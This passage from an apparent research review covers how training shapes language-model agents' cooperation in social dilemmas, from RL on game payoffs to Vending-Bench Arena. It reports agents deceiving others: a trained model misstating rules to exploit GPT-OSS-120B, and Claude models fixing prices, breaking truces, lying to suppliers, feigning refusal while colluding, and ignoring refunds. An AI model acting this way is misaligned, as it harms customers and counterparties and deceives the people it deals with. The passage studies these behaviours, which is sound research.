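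None of these later stages was designed to teach cooperation, which makes their effects on it hard to predict. Reinforcement learning on mathematics barely changed Nemotron-Cascade, but DeepSeekMath's contributions to the public good fell from 36% to 4% after it. The two models had different starting points and training methods, so the subject of the training is not enough to predict even the direction of the change.

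The ranking of models changed less between some stages than others. The table gives rank correlations for the seven lineages, calculated from their average cooperation rates with 40 visible rounds. With seven lineages, a correlation has to reach about 0.79 to meet the usual threshold for statistical significance.

| Game | Base with Aligned | SFT with Aligned |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods | −0.18 | 0.89 |
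| Donation | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| Common pool | −0.36 | 0.32 |

Knowing which base model cooperates most does not help predict which Aligned model will. The order after SFT carried over to the Aligned models almost perfectly in two games, which is one of the more encouraging results for predicting a successor's behaviour from an earlier version. It did not carry over in the common-pool game, where DeepSeekMath fell from first place to fifth, but that game also had the suspicious middle values.

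### Less like people, or less cooperative?

Researchers have also studied how well models predict what people do. This work is relevant to how far experiments with people can substitute for evidence about agents, because the agents firms deploy have normally been through post-training.

Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared how well 120 pairs of base and aligned models predicted 10,050 human decisions. The decisions came from bargaining, persuasion, price negotiation and two repeated games, one of them a prisoner's dilemma. The researchers gave each model the interaction up to each decision and recorded the probability it assigned to each option. The base model's probabilities correlated more strongly with people's choices than the aligned model's did in 213 of 235 valid comparisons.

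About half of the possible comparisons were invalid because one of the models put too little probability on the permitted answers or both predicted poorly. Without this filter, the base models won 380 comparisons and lost 100, so their advantage shrinks to about four to one. The human players also faced language models, not other people, although nobody had told them so for certain.

The base models' advantage depended on the history of play. In the first round, aligned models made better predictions in bargaining, persuasion and negotiation. From the second round on, base models won the comparisons by 82 to 4 in bargaining and 56 to 1 in negotiation. Aligned models also won 57 of 71 comparisons on one-shot textbook games and 62 of 90 on choices between lotteries. These results suggest that post-training did not simply damage the models, since that should have made them worse at all of these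 tasks.

Shapira and colleagues conclude that alignment shifts a model from describing what people do towards what they ought to do. "Ought" has two meanings here, which differ in a social dilemma. They begin their argument with answers that human raters approve of, such as cooperative and fair ones, but in the one-shot games they measure closeness to equilibrium, which in a prisoner's dilemma means defecting. The finding that aligned models predict choices closer to equilibrium is therefore no evidence that they expect people to be nicer.

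A model's correlation with human choices isn't evidence of how the model itself would play. A model can correctly predict that an angry customer will walk away from a negotiation and still choose to keep negotiating. Correlation also doesn't depend on the average probability of cooperation, so if one model's probabilities are all 30 percentage points higher than another's, the two have the same correlation with human choices.

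Six of the seven base models in *Coopshift* are also in this study, including the base version of Llama-3.1-8B. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.45 with people's decisions to accept or reject offers in bargaining, among the best results for that game, while Meta's instruction-tuned version showed essentially no correlation. When the base model played the public goods game, it contributed 98% of the time whatever the payoffs. It evidently contains useful information about how people react to one another, but its own moves reflect little of it.

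In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) found that post-training makes models resemble people less in experiments well beyond games. They assembled nearly 26 million responses from about 208,000 participants in psychological experiments and measured how much probability models gave to each response. Post-trained models predicted the responses less well than their base models in almost every direct comparison across three model families. The average differences were small, at 0.11 standard deviations for instruction-tuned models and 0.14 for reasoning models, both below the 0.2 that psychologists usually call a small effect. Post-trained models also picked the participant's actual response less often, so the fact that their answers vary less than people's doesn't fully explain their worse predictions.

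Binz and colleagues tracked the gap over time in only one model family, where it grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even though the base models kept getting better at predicting people. Evidence that an older chatbot behaved like a human participant may therefore be a weak guide to how its successors behave. Telling a model about a participant's age, education and questionnaire answers didn't help, with effects between −0.02 and 0.02.

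A model can become less human-like while becoming either more or less cooperative. People's contributions to a public good tend to decline over repeated rounds. Zephyr's Aligned model contributed 89% of the time over 200 rounds, up from 48% at Base, so it became more cooperative and quite possibly less like people. DeepSeekMath's contribution rate fell from 99% to 4%, neither of which looks like human behavior.

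Post-training doesn't have to make models less human-like. Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur, a model trained further on people's choices in some of these experiments, and it predicted people better by 0.28 standard deviations on tasks it had never seen. The effect of a training stage evidently depends more on what it rewards than on whether it comes after pretraining, and agents that learn from their own earnings are rewarded for something very different from matching human choices.

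## Training agents by reinforcement learning on their own payoffs

Reinforcement learning (RL) makes an agent more likely to repeat behaviour that earned more reward. If the reward is the agent's own score in a social dilemma, the agent may learn to stop cooperating, however cooperative it was when only prompted. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, using open-weight Qwen, Llama and Gemma models of up to about 8 billion parameters. Every model became greedy under standard RL training.

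### How an agent learns from its earnings

In the standard version, two copies of a model play many complete ten-round games. For each round, a program adds up what an agent earned from that round to the end of the game, counting later rounds slightly less. It then subtracts the average of that round's total across the other games in the group. The result is the advantage of the agent's move.

If an agent earned 12, 15, 18 and 27 points in a group of four games, the 27-point game beat the average of the other three by 12, so the program adjusts the model to make the moves in that game more likely. The 12-point game fell 8 short of the average of the other three, so those moves become less likely. The games in a group share the same random set-up, which keeps the program from rewarding an agent for a lucky set-up. The method adapts GRPO, which DeepSeek's researchers introduced for training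 models on mathematics.

Each update depends on what earned more against the partner as it currently plays, and takes no account of the partner learning too. Piche and colleagues used prisoner's dilemma payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, which give these totals over ten rounds, ignoring the discount on later ones:

| How the partner plays | Always cooperating earns | Always defecting earns |
|---|---|---|
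| Always cooperates | 30 | 50 |
| Tosses a coin each round | 15 | 30 |
| Always defects | 0 | 10 |
| Cooperates first, then copies the agent's last move | 30 | 14 |

Cooperating earns more than defecting only in the last row. If a model starts out fairly cooperative but hardly reacts to what its partner does, defecting earns more, so training makes the model defect more often. Its partner is a copy of the same model, so it defects more too, and both earn less. Training doesn't correct this, because it compares each game with others from the same stage of training, when everyone's earnings have fallen. Once both agents nearly always defect, an agent that tries cooperating usually loses a point.

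### Three games, one outcome

In the prisoner's dilemma, Piche and colleagues removed the game's name and called the moves A and B. Every model started training with more than 1 point per round, the payoff for mutual defection, and drifted down to 1. Researchers had seen the same decline in small neural networks since the 1990s, but those networks started with no knowledge of people. It was unclear whether the habits a language model learns from human writing and post-training would prevent it.

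In the other two games, agents divide items. In Split No-Comm, two agents divide hats, books and balls, and both know what each item is worth to each of them. They simultaneously say how many of each they want. If they ask for more than there is, the program divides the items in proportion to the requests. Both do best over many rounds if each item goes to the agent that values it more.

Trust-and-Split has only ten coins, but adds private information and conversation. Each agent gets a rock, paper or scissors hand that the other can't see. A coin is worth 10 points to the agent with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. The agents exchange messages, make their requests, and then see each other's hands and requests. If both ask for every coin, they get five each, worth 50 points to one and 5 to the other, an average of 27.5. If the agent with the losing hand asks for nothing, the winner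 gets 100 points, and the average is 50. So the loser can give up 5 points to earn its partner 50 more, and can expect its partner to do the same when the hands are reversed.

The Qwen models briefly did better than greedy play in both games before falling back to it. The Llama and Gemma models started poorly and moved directly to greedy play. In Split No-Comm, trained agents asked for the maximum of every item, including those they valued less. In Trust-and-Split, they told each other the truth about their hands and then asked for all the coins.

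The fixed length of the games probably isn't the cause, because Piche and colleagues found no difference when they trained with games of random length. But the training did little to preserve the models' original behavior. It rewarded only points, apart from a small bonus for varied output in the prisoner's dilemma. Developers often penalize drift from the original model, but here that penalty was zero in the prisoner's dilemma and very small in the other games.

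Test results from before this training would have poorly predicted how much the models cooperated afterwards. The models' ranking on such a test would not have been useful either, because they all ended at about the same payoff. The older results on small networks did predict the direction of the change.

### A small model that cheated a larger one

Piche and colleagues then trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to play Trust-and-Split against the much larger GPT-OSS-120B, which was not trained further. After about 50 training steps, the smaller model began to earn more at the larger one's expense, partly by misstating the rules. When it held scissors and GPT-OSS-120B held rock, it claimed that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get more coins. GPT-OSS-120B accepted the claim. In the exchange the researchers print, its reasoning was about arithmetic and didn't mention that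 its partner might be lying.

Training rewarded the small model only for points, not for lying. Lying would have gained it much less against a copy of itself that always asked for everything, which may be why the agents trained in self-play were honest about their hands. An agent trained on its own payoffs can therefore learn different bad habits depending on its partners.

GPT-OSS-120B was running at low reasoning effort and could not learn from being cheated, so the result probably overstates how long such a trick would last. A second agent learned to exploit GPT-5 nano in the same way, but the researchers could afford only one run. Both exploited models are more than a year old. Each run against GPT-OSS-120B took only about 56 hours on a single graphics processor, so even if large developers never train agents this way, one of their customers' trading partners might.

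### Advantage Alignment

Piche and colleagues also tried to train agents that cooperate without being easy to exploit. They adapted Advantage Alignment, an earlier algorithm for small networks, which changes how much credit each move gets. Standard training uses the agent's own advantage in round *t*, *A*₁(*t*). Advantage Alignment uses

*A*₁(*t*) + *β* × *γ* × *A*₂(*t*) × [sum over earlier rounds *k* of *γ*^(*t*−*k*) × *A*₁(*k*)]

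*A*₂(*t*) is the partner's advantage in the same round, which is positive if the partner did better than average from that point on. The sum in brackets measures how well the agent has done so far. The discount *γ* is slightly below 1, so recent rounds count for more. *β* sets the strength of the added term, and when it is zero, training is standard.

Multiplying the partner's advantage by the agent's own record produces reciprocity:

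| | Move that helps the partner | Move that hurts the partner |
|---|---|---|
| Agent has done well so far | More likely | Less likely |
| Agent has done badly so far | Less likely | More likely |

For the prisoner's dilemma, *β* was 0.5 and *γ* was 0.9. If the agent's advantages were 2 in the first round and 1 in the second, their discounted sum would be 0.81 × 2 + 0.9 × 1, or 2.52. If cooperating in the third round then had an advantage of −1 for the agent and 3 for its partner, the credit would be −1 + 0.45 × 3 × 2.52, or about 2.4. Training would therefore reinforce a move that standard training would discourage. If the first two advantages were −2 and −1 instead, the credit would be about −4.4, and the agent would learn not to help a partner that had treated it badly.

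The researchers also had the agent play half its training games against earlier versions of itself, to expose it to a wider range of behaviour. In the prisoner's dilemma, trained Qwen agents averaged 2.96 points a round against themselves, where full cooperation earns 3. Agents trained without the added term averaged 1.0, even though they also played against their earlier versions. Both sets of agents started from the same model and received the same payoffs. Training an agent on its own payoffs therefore doesn't have to make it defect, and knowing only what a developer rewards isn't enough to predict whether its agents will cooperate.

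Trust-and-Split shows how the trained agents treat different partners. The table gives average points per round, and "team reward" means ordinary reinforcement learning on the two players' combined payoff.

| First agent, second agent | First earns | Second earns |
|---|---|---|
| Own payoff, own payoff | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Team reward, team reward | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Team reward, own payoff | 17.5 | 50.6 |
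| Advantage Alignment, Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment, own payoff | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment, team reward | 44.9 | 37.1 |

Agents trained on the team reward did best when paired with each other and worst when paired with a greedy agent. Advantage Alignment agents lost only a little to greedy partners, but they also took somewhat more than their share from generous partners. When Piche and colleagues used standard RL to train a new agent against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent, the new agent learned to cooperate because no other strategy gave it a higher reward. The behavior that emerges when agents are selected for their payoffs depends on which other agents are already present, as it did in *CoopEval*'s simulation of users switching models.

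The method isn't reliable yet. Two of the eight runs in each splitting game ended at the greedy payoff, and one run in the prisoner's dilemma was unstable. The Trust-and-Split average of 41.6 therefore combines two quite different outcomes. If two runs earned 27.5, the other six must have averaged about 46. A developer who trained one agent would probably get a good reciprocator, with perhaps a one-in-four chance of a greedy one, and would have to test the agent to find out which it was.

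The method failed on Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model from another family. Piche and colleagues trained it on Trust-and-Split with the settings they had used for Qwen, and in all three runs its output became malformed after roughly 400 steps. They had not tuned the settings for Olmo, which may explain the failure, but the successful results come only from Qwen 2.5 models in two-player games. Training also requires the partner's payoffs. A firm has these when it trains an agent against copies of that agent, but usually not when the agent learns from real dealings with competitors.

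Telling a model to reciprocate was less effective than training it. Piche and colleagues prompted an untrained model to play tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the partner's last move. The model did this in the prisoner's dilemma but did not cooperate reliably in the two splitting games, where it has to work out what counts as cooperating.

### Putting a moral rule in the reward

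Another approach is to change the agent's reward. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, trained the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 on a repeated prisoner's dilemma. One version learned from its own payoffs in the game. A utilitarian version learned from both players' combined payoffs, and a deontological version lost points if it defected against a partner that had just cooperated.

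These rewards change the game the agent is playing. With the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 from Piche and colleagues' game, two cooperators earn 6 in total, a cooperator and a defector earn 5, and two defectors earn 2. A utilitarian agent gains by cooperating whatever its partner does, so it no longer faces a dilemma. It will also keep cooperating with a partner that always defects, as did the agents that Piche and colleagues trained on the team reward. The deontological rule leaves an agent less open to this exploitation, because it forbids only unprovoked defection and still allows retaliation.

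Tennant and colleagues also gave moral rewards to agents that had learned to play selfishly, and found that the agents could unlearn the selfish strategy. This suggests that the defection RL produces isn't permanent, at least in a small model playing a simple game. Further training can also make a cooperative agent selfish, so a firm that buys one and trains it on profit could undo the developer's work.

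Some, but not all, of the moral strategies carried over to other simple two-player games. *MoralReason* (2025) argues that the training and test games were too similar to prove that the agents had learned a general moral rule. This objection is fair, because an agent can do well in several two-by-two games just by associating a move with a pattern of earlier moves.

### Training on games of hidden roles

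Hidden-role games such as Avalon and Werewolf are closer to ordinary social life than games defined by a payoff table. Players secretly belong to opposing sides, and they talk, accuse one another and vote. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) trained models of 4 to 14 billion parameters on these games in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*. Rewarding only the final win or loss worked poorly. In Werewolf, the share of games won peaked at about 88% but ended at about 38%. In Avalon, it rose from 23% to 39%.

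Rewards for narrower skills worked better. When Zhang and colleagues rewarded a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model for guessing which side each player was on in Avalon, its accuracy rose from about 55% to 78%. Models also learned to steer other players' votes when they were rewarded directly for doing so. Some of the numbers may change, because the paper describes one of its curves as a placeholder for an unfinished run.

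*Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (2026) had more success with rewards based on the result of the game. Its 4-billion-parameter Qwen model won 33% of games against a larger Gemma model before any training, 57% after learning from examples of play and 81% after RL. RL may have worked better here because the model could already play competently when it began. But models of two other sizes, which gained 32 and 21 percentage points from RL in the games they had trained on, gained only 4 and 7 in new hidden-role games. The models' playing strength did not change significantly in normal-form games, the family of simple payoff-table games that includes the prisoner's dilemma.

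Both studies measured how well models compete and read other players, not how willing they are to cooperate. A model that reads other players better could cooperate more, if it uses that skill to find partners who deserve trust, or less, if it uses it to find partners who are easy to deceive.

### Prompted agents, trained agents and people in one game

*Evaluating LLM Agents as Human Simulators in Climate Social Dilemmas* (2026) compares prompted models directly with agents trained on their own payoffs. It uses InvestESG, a simulation in which companies decide how much of their capital to spend on limiting climate change and investors choose which companies to fund. Any company's spending lowers the risk of disasters for all of them, so each gains by letting the others pay. The experiment had three companies, five investors and ten steps, each representing a decade.

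The researchers ran the game with prompted GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, and with small neural networks trained by RL to maximise their own profit. They also trained a "social planner", a single network that controlled all the companies' capital and maximised total profit. The RL agents spent little on mitigation. The prompted models spent far more, even more than the planner, so they overspent by the simulation's own standard of total profit.

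Poor arithmetic explains part of this. When the researchers added a table of costs and benefits to the prompt, both models spent less, though still more than the planner. Removing all mention of climate also reduced the excess but did not eliminate it. In the original prompt, the researchers told each model that it was its company's chief sustainability officer, which may have encouraged it to spend, although they also told it to maximise capital growth. In the version without climate language, they labelled the mitigation choice "Option 1", so a preference for the first option could explain some of the remaining spending.

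The paper concludes that prompted models behave more like people than RL agents do. Its evidence about people comes from one game played by three participants. The participants also spent more than the planner, but one game can't show how people usually play, and the researchers call the study preliminary.

The comparison between the two kinds of agent is more useful, but they differ in two ways. The prompted agents were language models with no training on the game, while the RL agents were small networks with no pretraining on text. If the networks acted more selfishly, the cause could be their training or their lack of prior knowledge about cooperation. Piche and colleagues' results suggest that training could be enough, since their language models had that knowledge and still stopped cooperating. Training a language model on its own profits in InvestESG would settle the matter for this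 game, but nobody seems to have done it. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) applies Advantage Alignment to the simulation and works out when a company's interests there diverge from everyone else's.

The order of prompted and trained agents could also reverse. When the researchers gave the simulated investors motives based on a survey of real investors, about half had no interest in sustainability, and the companies run by GPT-4.1 spent less than the RL agents. Letting companies talk also reduced their spending. Some proposed that everyone spend nothing, so that no company could attract investors by looking greener than the rest. In GovSim, by contrast, agents overused the resource more when they couldn't talk. Communication helps a group agree, but companies competing for investors may want to agree on something different from fishers sharing a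 lake. Spending less was not necessarily worse here, since it brought the companies closer to the planner's choice.

### From game payoffs to ordinary agent training

Developers train most commercial agents on single-agent tasks. A coding agent, for example, edits a program and earns a reward if the program passes its tests. No partner loses when the agent does well, so the agent doesn't learn to defect the way Piche and colleagues' models did. Their result is a warning about training that firms might adopt for agents that bargain or trade, not a description of current agents.

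Training on one kind of task can still change behaviour on another. *Coopshift* comes closest to testing this directly for coding, but only in one model lineage, where cooperation fell slightly after RL on programming and on software repair when the game history was long. No published experiment seems to have trained agents by RL on tool use or business tasks in general and then measured how they play social dilemmas, so the effect of most commercial agent training on cooperation is unknown.

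Training that includes no games can also affect how models play them. *Social Priors* (2026) trained models on descriptions of AI users as either prosocial or antisocial, then had them play a trust game. The model decided how much of $10 to send to another player, who received three times that amount and could return some of it. OLMo sent a stranger $2.30 on average before this training, $3.40 after the prosocial descriptions and $1.10 after the antisocial ones. But in another model, both kinds of description raised the amount sent. Even the direction of the effect would have been hard to predict from the content of the training.

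*SPIRAL* (2025) found that RL on zero-sum games, where one player's gain is always the other's loss, improved models' general reasoning. This gives developers a reason to train on competitive games even if they don't want agents that compete. Such training could also make models less cooperative elsewhere, since players in a zero-sum game have nothing to gain from cooperating. An improvement in reasoning does not show whether this happens.

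The closest evidence on business goals is *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), which optimised models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. A 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, and a 7.5% increase in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation, even when the models were instructed to be truthful. The experiment measured harm to the audience rather than cooperation among the competitors, so these tasks are not social dilemmas. Still, the results suggest that optimising a model for commercial success can weaken good conduct that the success doesn't depend on, as optimising for points did in Trust-and-Split.

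Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games and found no common trend in cooperation across successive commercial generations. OpenAI's models went from cooperating 50.3% of the time to 1.5% over four generations, while Google's rose from 8.3% to 56.8%. These results are evidence against the idea that more ordinary post-training always makes models less cooperative, but they can't show what RL did, because the developers changed much more than their RL between generations.

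The 1.5% cooperation rate belongs to GPT-5 nano, the least cooperative model that Affonso tested. Piche and colleagues' trained agent learned to exploit the same model in a different game, Trust-and-Split, where GPT-5 nano treated what its partner told it about rock, paper and scissors as true. A buyer might reasonably have expected a model that almost never cooperates to be hard to exploit.

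## A simulated year of competing businesses

In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, one of the tests most like commercial work, a language model runs a vending machine for a simulated year. In the competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay one another. The agents have no payoff table and no action labelled "cooperate". They can still cooperate, mostly by agreeing to keep prices up, which makes their customers pay more.

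### The job

An agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for its spot. If it fails to pay for more than ten days in a row, its year ends early. It searches the internet for wholesalers, negotiates with them by email, and moves goods from storage to the machine. Sales depend on price, season, weather and the day of the week. Some suppliers quote absurd prices or change the terms after a deal, deliveries run late, and customers demand refunds.

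The prompt for the solo version tells the agent to maximise its profits and bank balance, and adds: "You will be judged solely on your bank account balance". Agents in the Arena are also scored individually, so they get no credit for what their rivals earn.

Over a full year, the agent goes through 3,000 to 6,000 messages and produces 60 to 100 million tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. A slide by Andon Labs' chief executive, Lukas Petersson, published by the conference organiser AI Engineer (2026), gives the length as about 2,000 turns, compared with 175 or fewer for the other benchmarks it lists. No model can process all of that at once. RDCO's *Vending-Bench* (2026), a secondary account, gives the memory limit as about 69,000 tokens, roughly a thousandth of what the agent writes in a year. The agent can take notes and set reminders, so whether it remembers in October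 that a rival broke a promise in March may depend on what it wrote down.

Memory seems to affect how well the agents do. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, did better at a lower reasoning setting than at the highest one. At the highest setting, it wrote about five times as much reasoning and condensed its history more than twice as often. Andon Labs suspects that the model lost too much information as a result.

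The Arena adds competition for customers, who almost always buy from the machine with the lowest prices. According to the Japanese news site TechFeed, the agents in the July 2026 games knew that their rivals were AIs, but not which model ran which machine, because the agents used human names. Agents could report one another to management. Every report got the same automatic reply saying that management might or might not act on it, and nothing further happened, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026).

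### A price floor is a prisoner's dilemma

In one of the July games, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that all the sellers charge at least $2.15 for drinks that cost them $1.50 a bottle. The others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch report quoted by Reece (2026).

A simpler market with two sellers and invented sales figures shows why such agreements are fragile. Each week, 100 customers buy one bottle each from the cheaper machine, or split evenly between the two if the prices match. Each seller can keep to the agreed $2.15 or charge $1.90.

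| Prices | Seller A's profit | Seller B's profit | Customers pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both charge $2.15 | $32.50 | $32.50 | $215 |
| A charges $1.90, B charges $2.15 | $40 | $0 | $190 |
| A charges $2.15, B charges $1.90 | $0 | $40 | $190 |
| Both charge $1.90 | $20 | $20 | $190 |

Each seller earns more by charging $1.90, whatever the other does, but both earn less if they both charge $1.90 than if they both keep to the agreed price. The sellers are therefore in a prisoner's dilemma, and keeping to the agreement is the cooperative action.

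Sol's trick is even more tempting, because a seller who charges $2.14 while the other charges $2.15 makes $64 that week, almost twice the cartel profit. Suppose the other seller then drops to $1.90 permanently and the cheat has to match it. If each week has a 90% chance of being followed by another, keeping the agreement earns $325 on average and cheating earns $244. If the chance is only 50%, keeping the agreement earns $65 and cheating earns $84. The two earn the same when the chance is about 72%.

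Agents in the Arena know that the year will end, so purely selfish agents who reason backward from the end would have no reason to keep an agreement at any point. If the agents instead behave as people do in games of fixed length, price agreements should hold for much of the year and break towards the end. Somebody with the full logs could check this.

In the first row, the customers pay $25 more in total, which is what the two sellers gain between them. If the higher price also puts off ten of the customers, each seller earns $29.25, still well above $20. The sellers together gain $18.50, but the other 90 customers pay $22.50 more and ten people go without a drink, so the agreement now does more harm than good overall.

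A researcher who scored only the sellers would record a cooperation rate of 100% in the row that is worst for customers. An agent that breaks a price agreement betrays its partners but helps its customers, so a cooperation rate in a market means little until the researcher says whose welfare counts. Most of the earlier testbeds didn't have this problem, because nobody outside the group stood to lose when the fishers caught less or the players gave more to the fund.

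How to interpret a broken agreement also depends on the agent's goal. TechRepublic describes the mission in the July games as making more money than the other models, whereas the goal in the solo prompt is only a high balance. For an agent that wants to beat a single rival, the first and last rows of the table are equally good, since the two sellers tie in both. Such an agent can gain from an agreement only by breaking it. With three or more sellers, two of them could still gain on a third by working together.

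### From Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Opus 5.5

The first widely reported cartel came in February 2026. The business magazine Inc. reports that Claude Opus 4.6, competing against GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.5, proposed that they coordinate prices. According to the fan site Claude World, it recruited all three. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that the price of bottled water rose to $3 and that Opus 4.6 congratulated itself. It also sent rivals to expensive suppliers, denied this months later, and sold chocolate bars at a markup to competitors that had run short.

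Opus 4.8, which Andon Labs tested in May, still fixed prices, but less often. In one game it raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34% after agreeing to collude. It also threatened a rival with a price war for charging less than the agreed price. Andon Labs found none of the other deceptive or power-seeking behaviour that it had seen in Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview. However, Opus 4.8 was worse at the job. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, and often left its machine mostly empty. It may have behaved better partly because it was less competent, although a model that can organise and enforce a price agreement can presumably also invent a supplier's quote.

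The trend then reversed twice. In June, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5, started every cartel in its games. In July, Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined a cartel in every game. In September, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found no collusion by any of these three models.

| Model | Arena games | Part in price agreements |
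|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 5 | Started all of them |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Same 5 | Accepted invitations but started none |
| GPT-5.5 | Same 5 | Never accepted |
| Claude Opus 5 | 6 | Proposed or joined them in all six games |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | Considered and rejected them about 30 times |
| GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 | Same 4 | None |

Anyone who predicted each Claude model's behavior from that of the model before it would have been wrong several times in eight months. This fits Affonso's finding that successive commercial models show no common trend in cooperation.

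The difference between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 is too large to attribute to chance. Opus 5 colluded in all six of its games and Opus 5.5 in none of its four, a split that would occur only once in 210 times if collusion had been equally likely in both sets. But the two versions also faced different rivals. Opus 5 played against GPT-5.6 Sol, which often proposed price floors, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, while Opus 5.5 played against two models that didn't collude. Opus 5.5's roughly 30 refusals suggest that the model itself had changed, but testing both versions against the same rivals would be much better evidence. Four games are also too few to call Opus 5.5 safe, because a model that colluded in half of its games would still have a one in 16 chance of not colluding in any of four.

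Andon Labs also compared Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 in internal business simulations separate from the Arena. Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally prone to collude, a gap at least this wide in either direction would appear about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, so some of its cartels may reflect how many emails it sent. Andon Labs found that this didn't fully explain the difference, because Fable 5's rate of emails about coordination was still more than twice Opus 4.8's after adjusting for total emails.

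The count of broken truces has a similar weakness. Over the six July games, Opus 5 broke 11 truces, GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one, according to TechRepublic. These counts measure how often each model betrayed its rivals. Without the number of truces each model entered, they can't establish how likely a model was to keep a given truce, or whether Opus 5 was the least reliable partner. An agent that makes 40 truces and breaks 11, for example, keeps a larger share of them than one that makes two and breaks both.

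### Solo money and Arena money

Opus 5 came second in the Arena, finishing with about $7,000. TechRepublic gives the result of the year of competition as $11,182, which was Opus 5's average balance in the solo version. This mistake makes the misconduct look more profitable than it was.

| Model | Solo balance | Arena balance |
|---|---|---|
| *July Arena round* | | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | about $7,400 |
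| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | about $7,000 |
| Kimi K3 | – | about $3,200 |
| *September Arena round* | | |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 |

All five models with both solo and Arena figures earned less when they had to share customers, by varying amounts. Opus 5.5's Arena balance was about 88% of its solo balance, and Opus 5's was about 63%. The July Arena figures come from TechFeed and the rest from Andon Labs.

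Two pairs of models also ranked in a different order when they competed than when they ran the business alone. Opus 5 did better than GPT-5.6 Sol alone but lost to it in competition, and Grok 4.7 did better than Opus 5.5 alone but finished slightly behind it in the Arena. Neither reversal is well established, because only $164 separated Grok and Opus 5.5 over four Arena games, and Opus 5's solo lead over Sol was smaller than the margin of error of about $2,100 that the leaderboard gives for Opus 5's average. Still, if running the same business without rivals gives only a rough idea of which model will do best against rivals, a ten-round matrix game is unlikely to give a better one.

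Winning did not require misconduct. In the July games, Opus 5 paid customers $8.54 in refunds and Sol paid $655, yet Sol finished ahead. If both sums cover all six games, refunds cost Sol about $109 a game, or 1.5% of its final balance.

### What a short game would have predicted

Someone who knew only the repeated prisoner's dilemma could have foreseen the agreements, the undercutting and the threats of retaliation. Opus 4.8's threat of a price war resembles the one in grim trigger, except that the model offered to forgive a rival that restored its prices.

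A one-round game would have been a poor guide, though. GPT-5.2 defected nearly every time in *CoopEval*'s one-round games, but it seems to have joined Opus 4.6's cartel. Repetition also raised cooperation in *CoopEval*, so a prediction based on the repeated games would have had the right direction.

A prediction about a model can be correct for the wrong reason, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 illustrates. It too defected in the one-round games, where the prompt told it to maximise its own points. In Vending-Bench it refused to collude, which counts as defection in the sellers' dilemma, but the reasoning quoted by Andon Labs puts ethics and integrity above short-term gains from collusion. The model apparently defected out of self-interest in the one-round games and out of concern for people other than the sellers in Vending-Bench. Its stated reason doesn't prove its motive, but these two motives would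 lead to opposite behaviour in a shared fishery, where restraint helps everyone.

Opus 4.8 gave different reasons for behaving well, and seemed to worry about punishment when it declined to do something unethical. In one case it noticed the tool for reporting unfair behaviour, decided that the rules didn't forbid price coordination, and went ahead with it. If fear of punishment drives the model, its conduct should improve when management fines offenders and get worse when agents learn that nobody reads the reports. Changing the automatic reply would be an easy way to test this.

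Counting agreements also misses some collusion. NeuronFeed's *Claude Fable 5 shows increased deception and price-fixing in AI safety tests* reports that in one case, Fable 5 told a rival it could not and would not fix prices, while privately planning to match the rival's higher prices because that would probably be most profitable for everyone. A count of cartels based on emails would record this as a refusal, even though customers still pay the high price. A two-action game without messages would correctly record it as cooperation between sellers.

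Other misconduct, such as lying to suppliers, is not possible in a game with only two actions. Opus 4.6 got a 40% discount by telling a supplier that it was a loyal customer who bought more than 500 units a month exclusively from that supplier, when it had been buying elsewhere. Opus 5.5 paid one supplier $1.35 for a can of soda but told another that it was paying $1.00, a price it had asked for and failed to get, and the second supplier matched the false price. On another occasion, Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as its previous distributor's prices. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in view or its reasoning shows that it made the number up, which excludes honest memory lapses.

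Withholding a refund is closer to a dictator game than a prisoner's dilemma, because the customer can do little but complain. In one run, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring refund emails would save money with no clear penalty. The London students' choices in dictator games had no visible connection with their everyday helpfulness, so it would be rash to assume that such games predict whether a model will pay refunds.

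A game that lets players talk can include lying, as Trust-and-Split did. But a single cooperation score couldn't describe the Arena's agents, because price-fixing and lying aren't reliably correlated.

| | Took part in price agreements | Stayed out of them |
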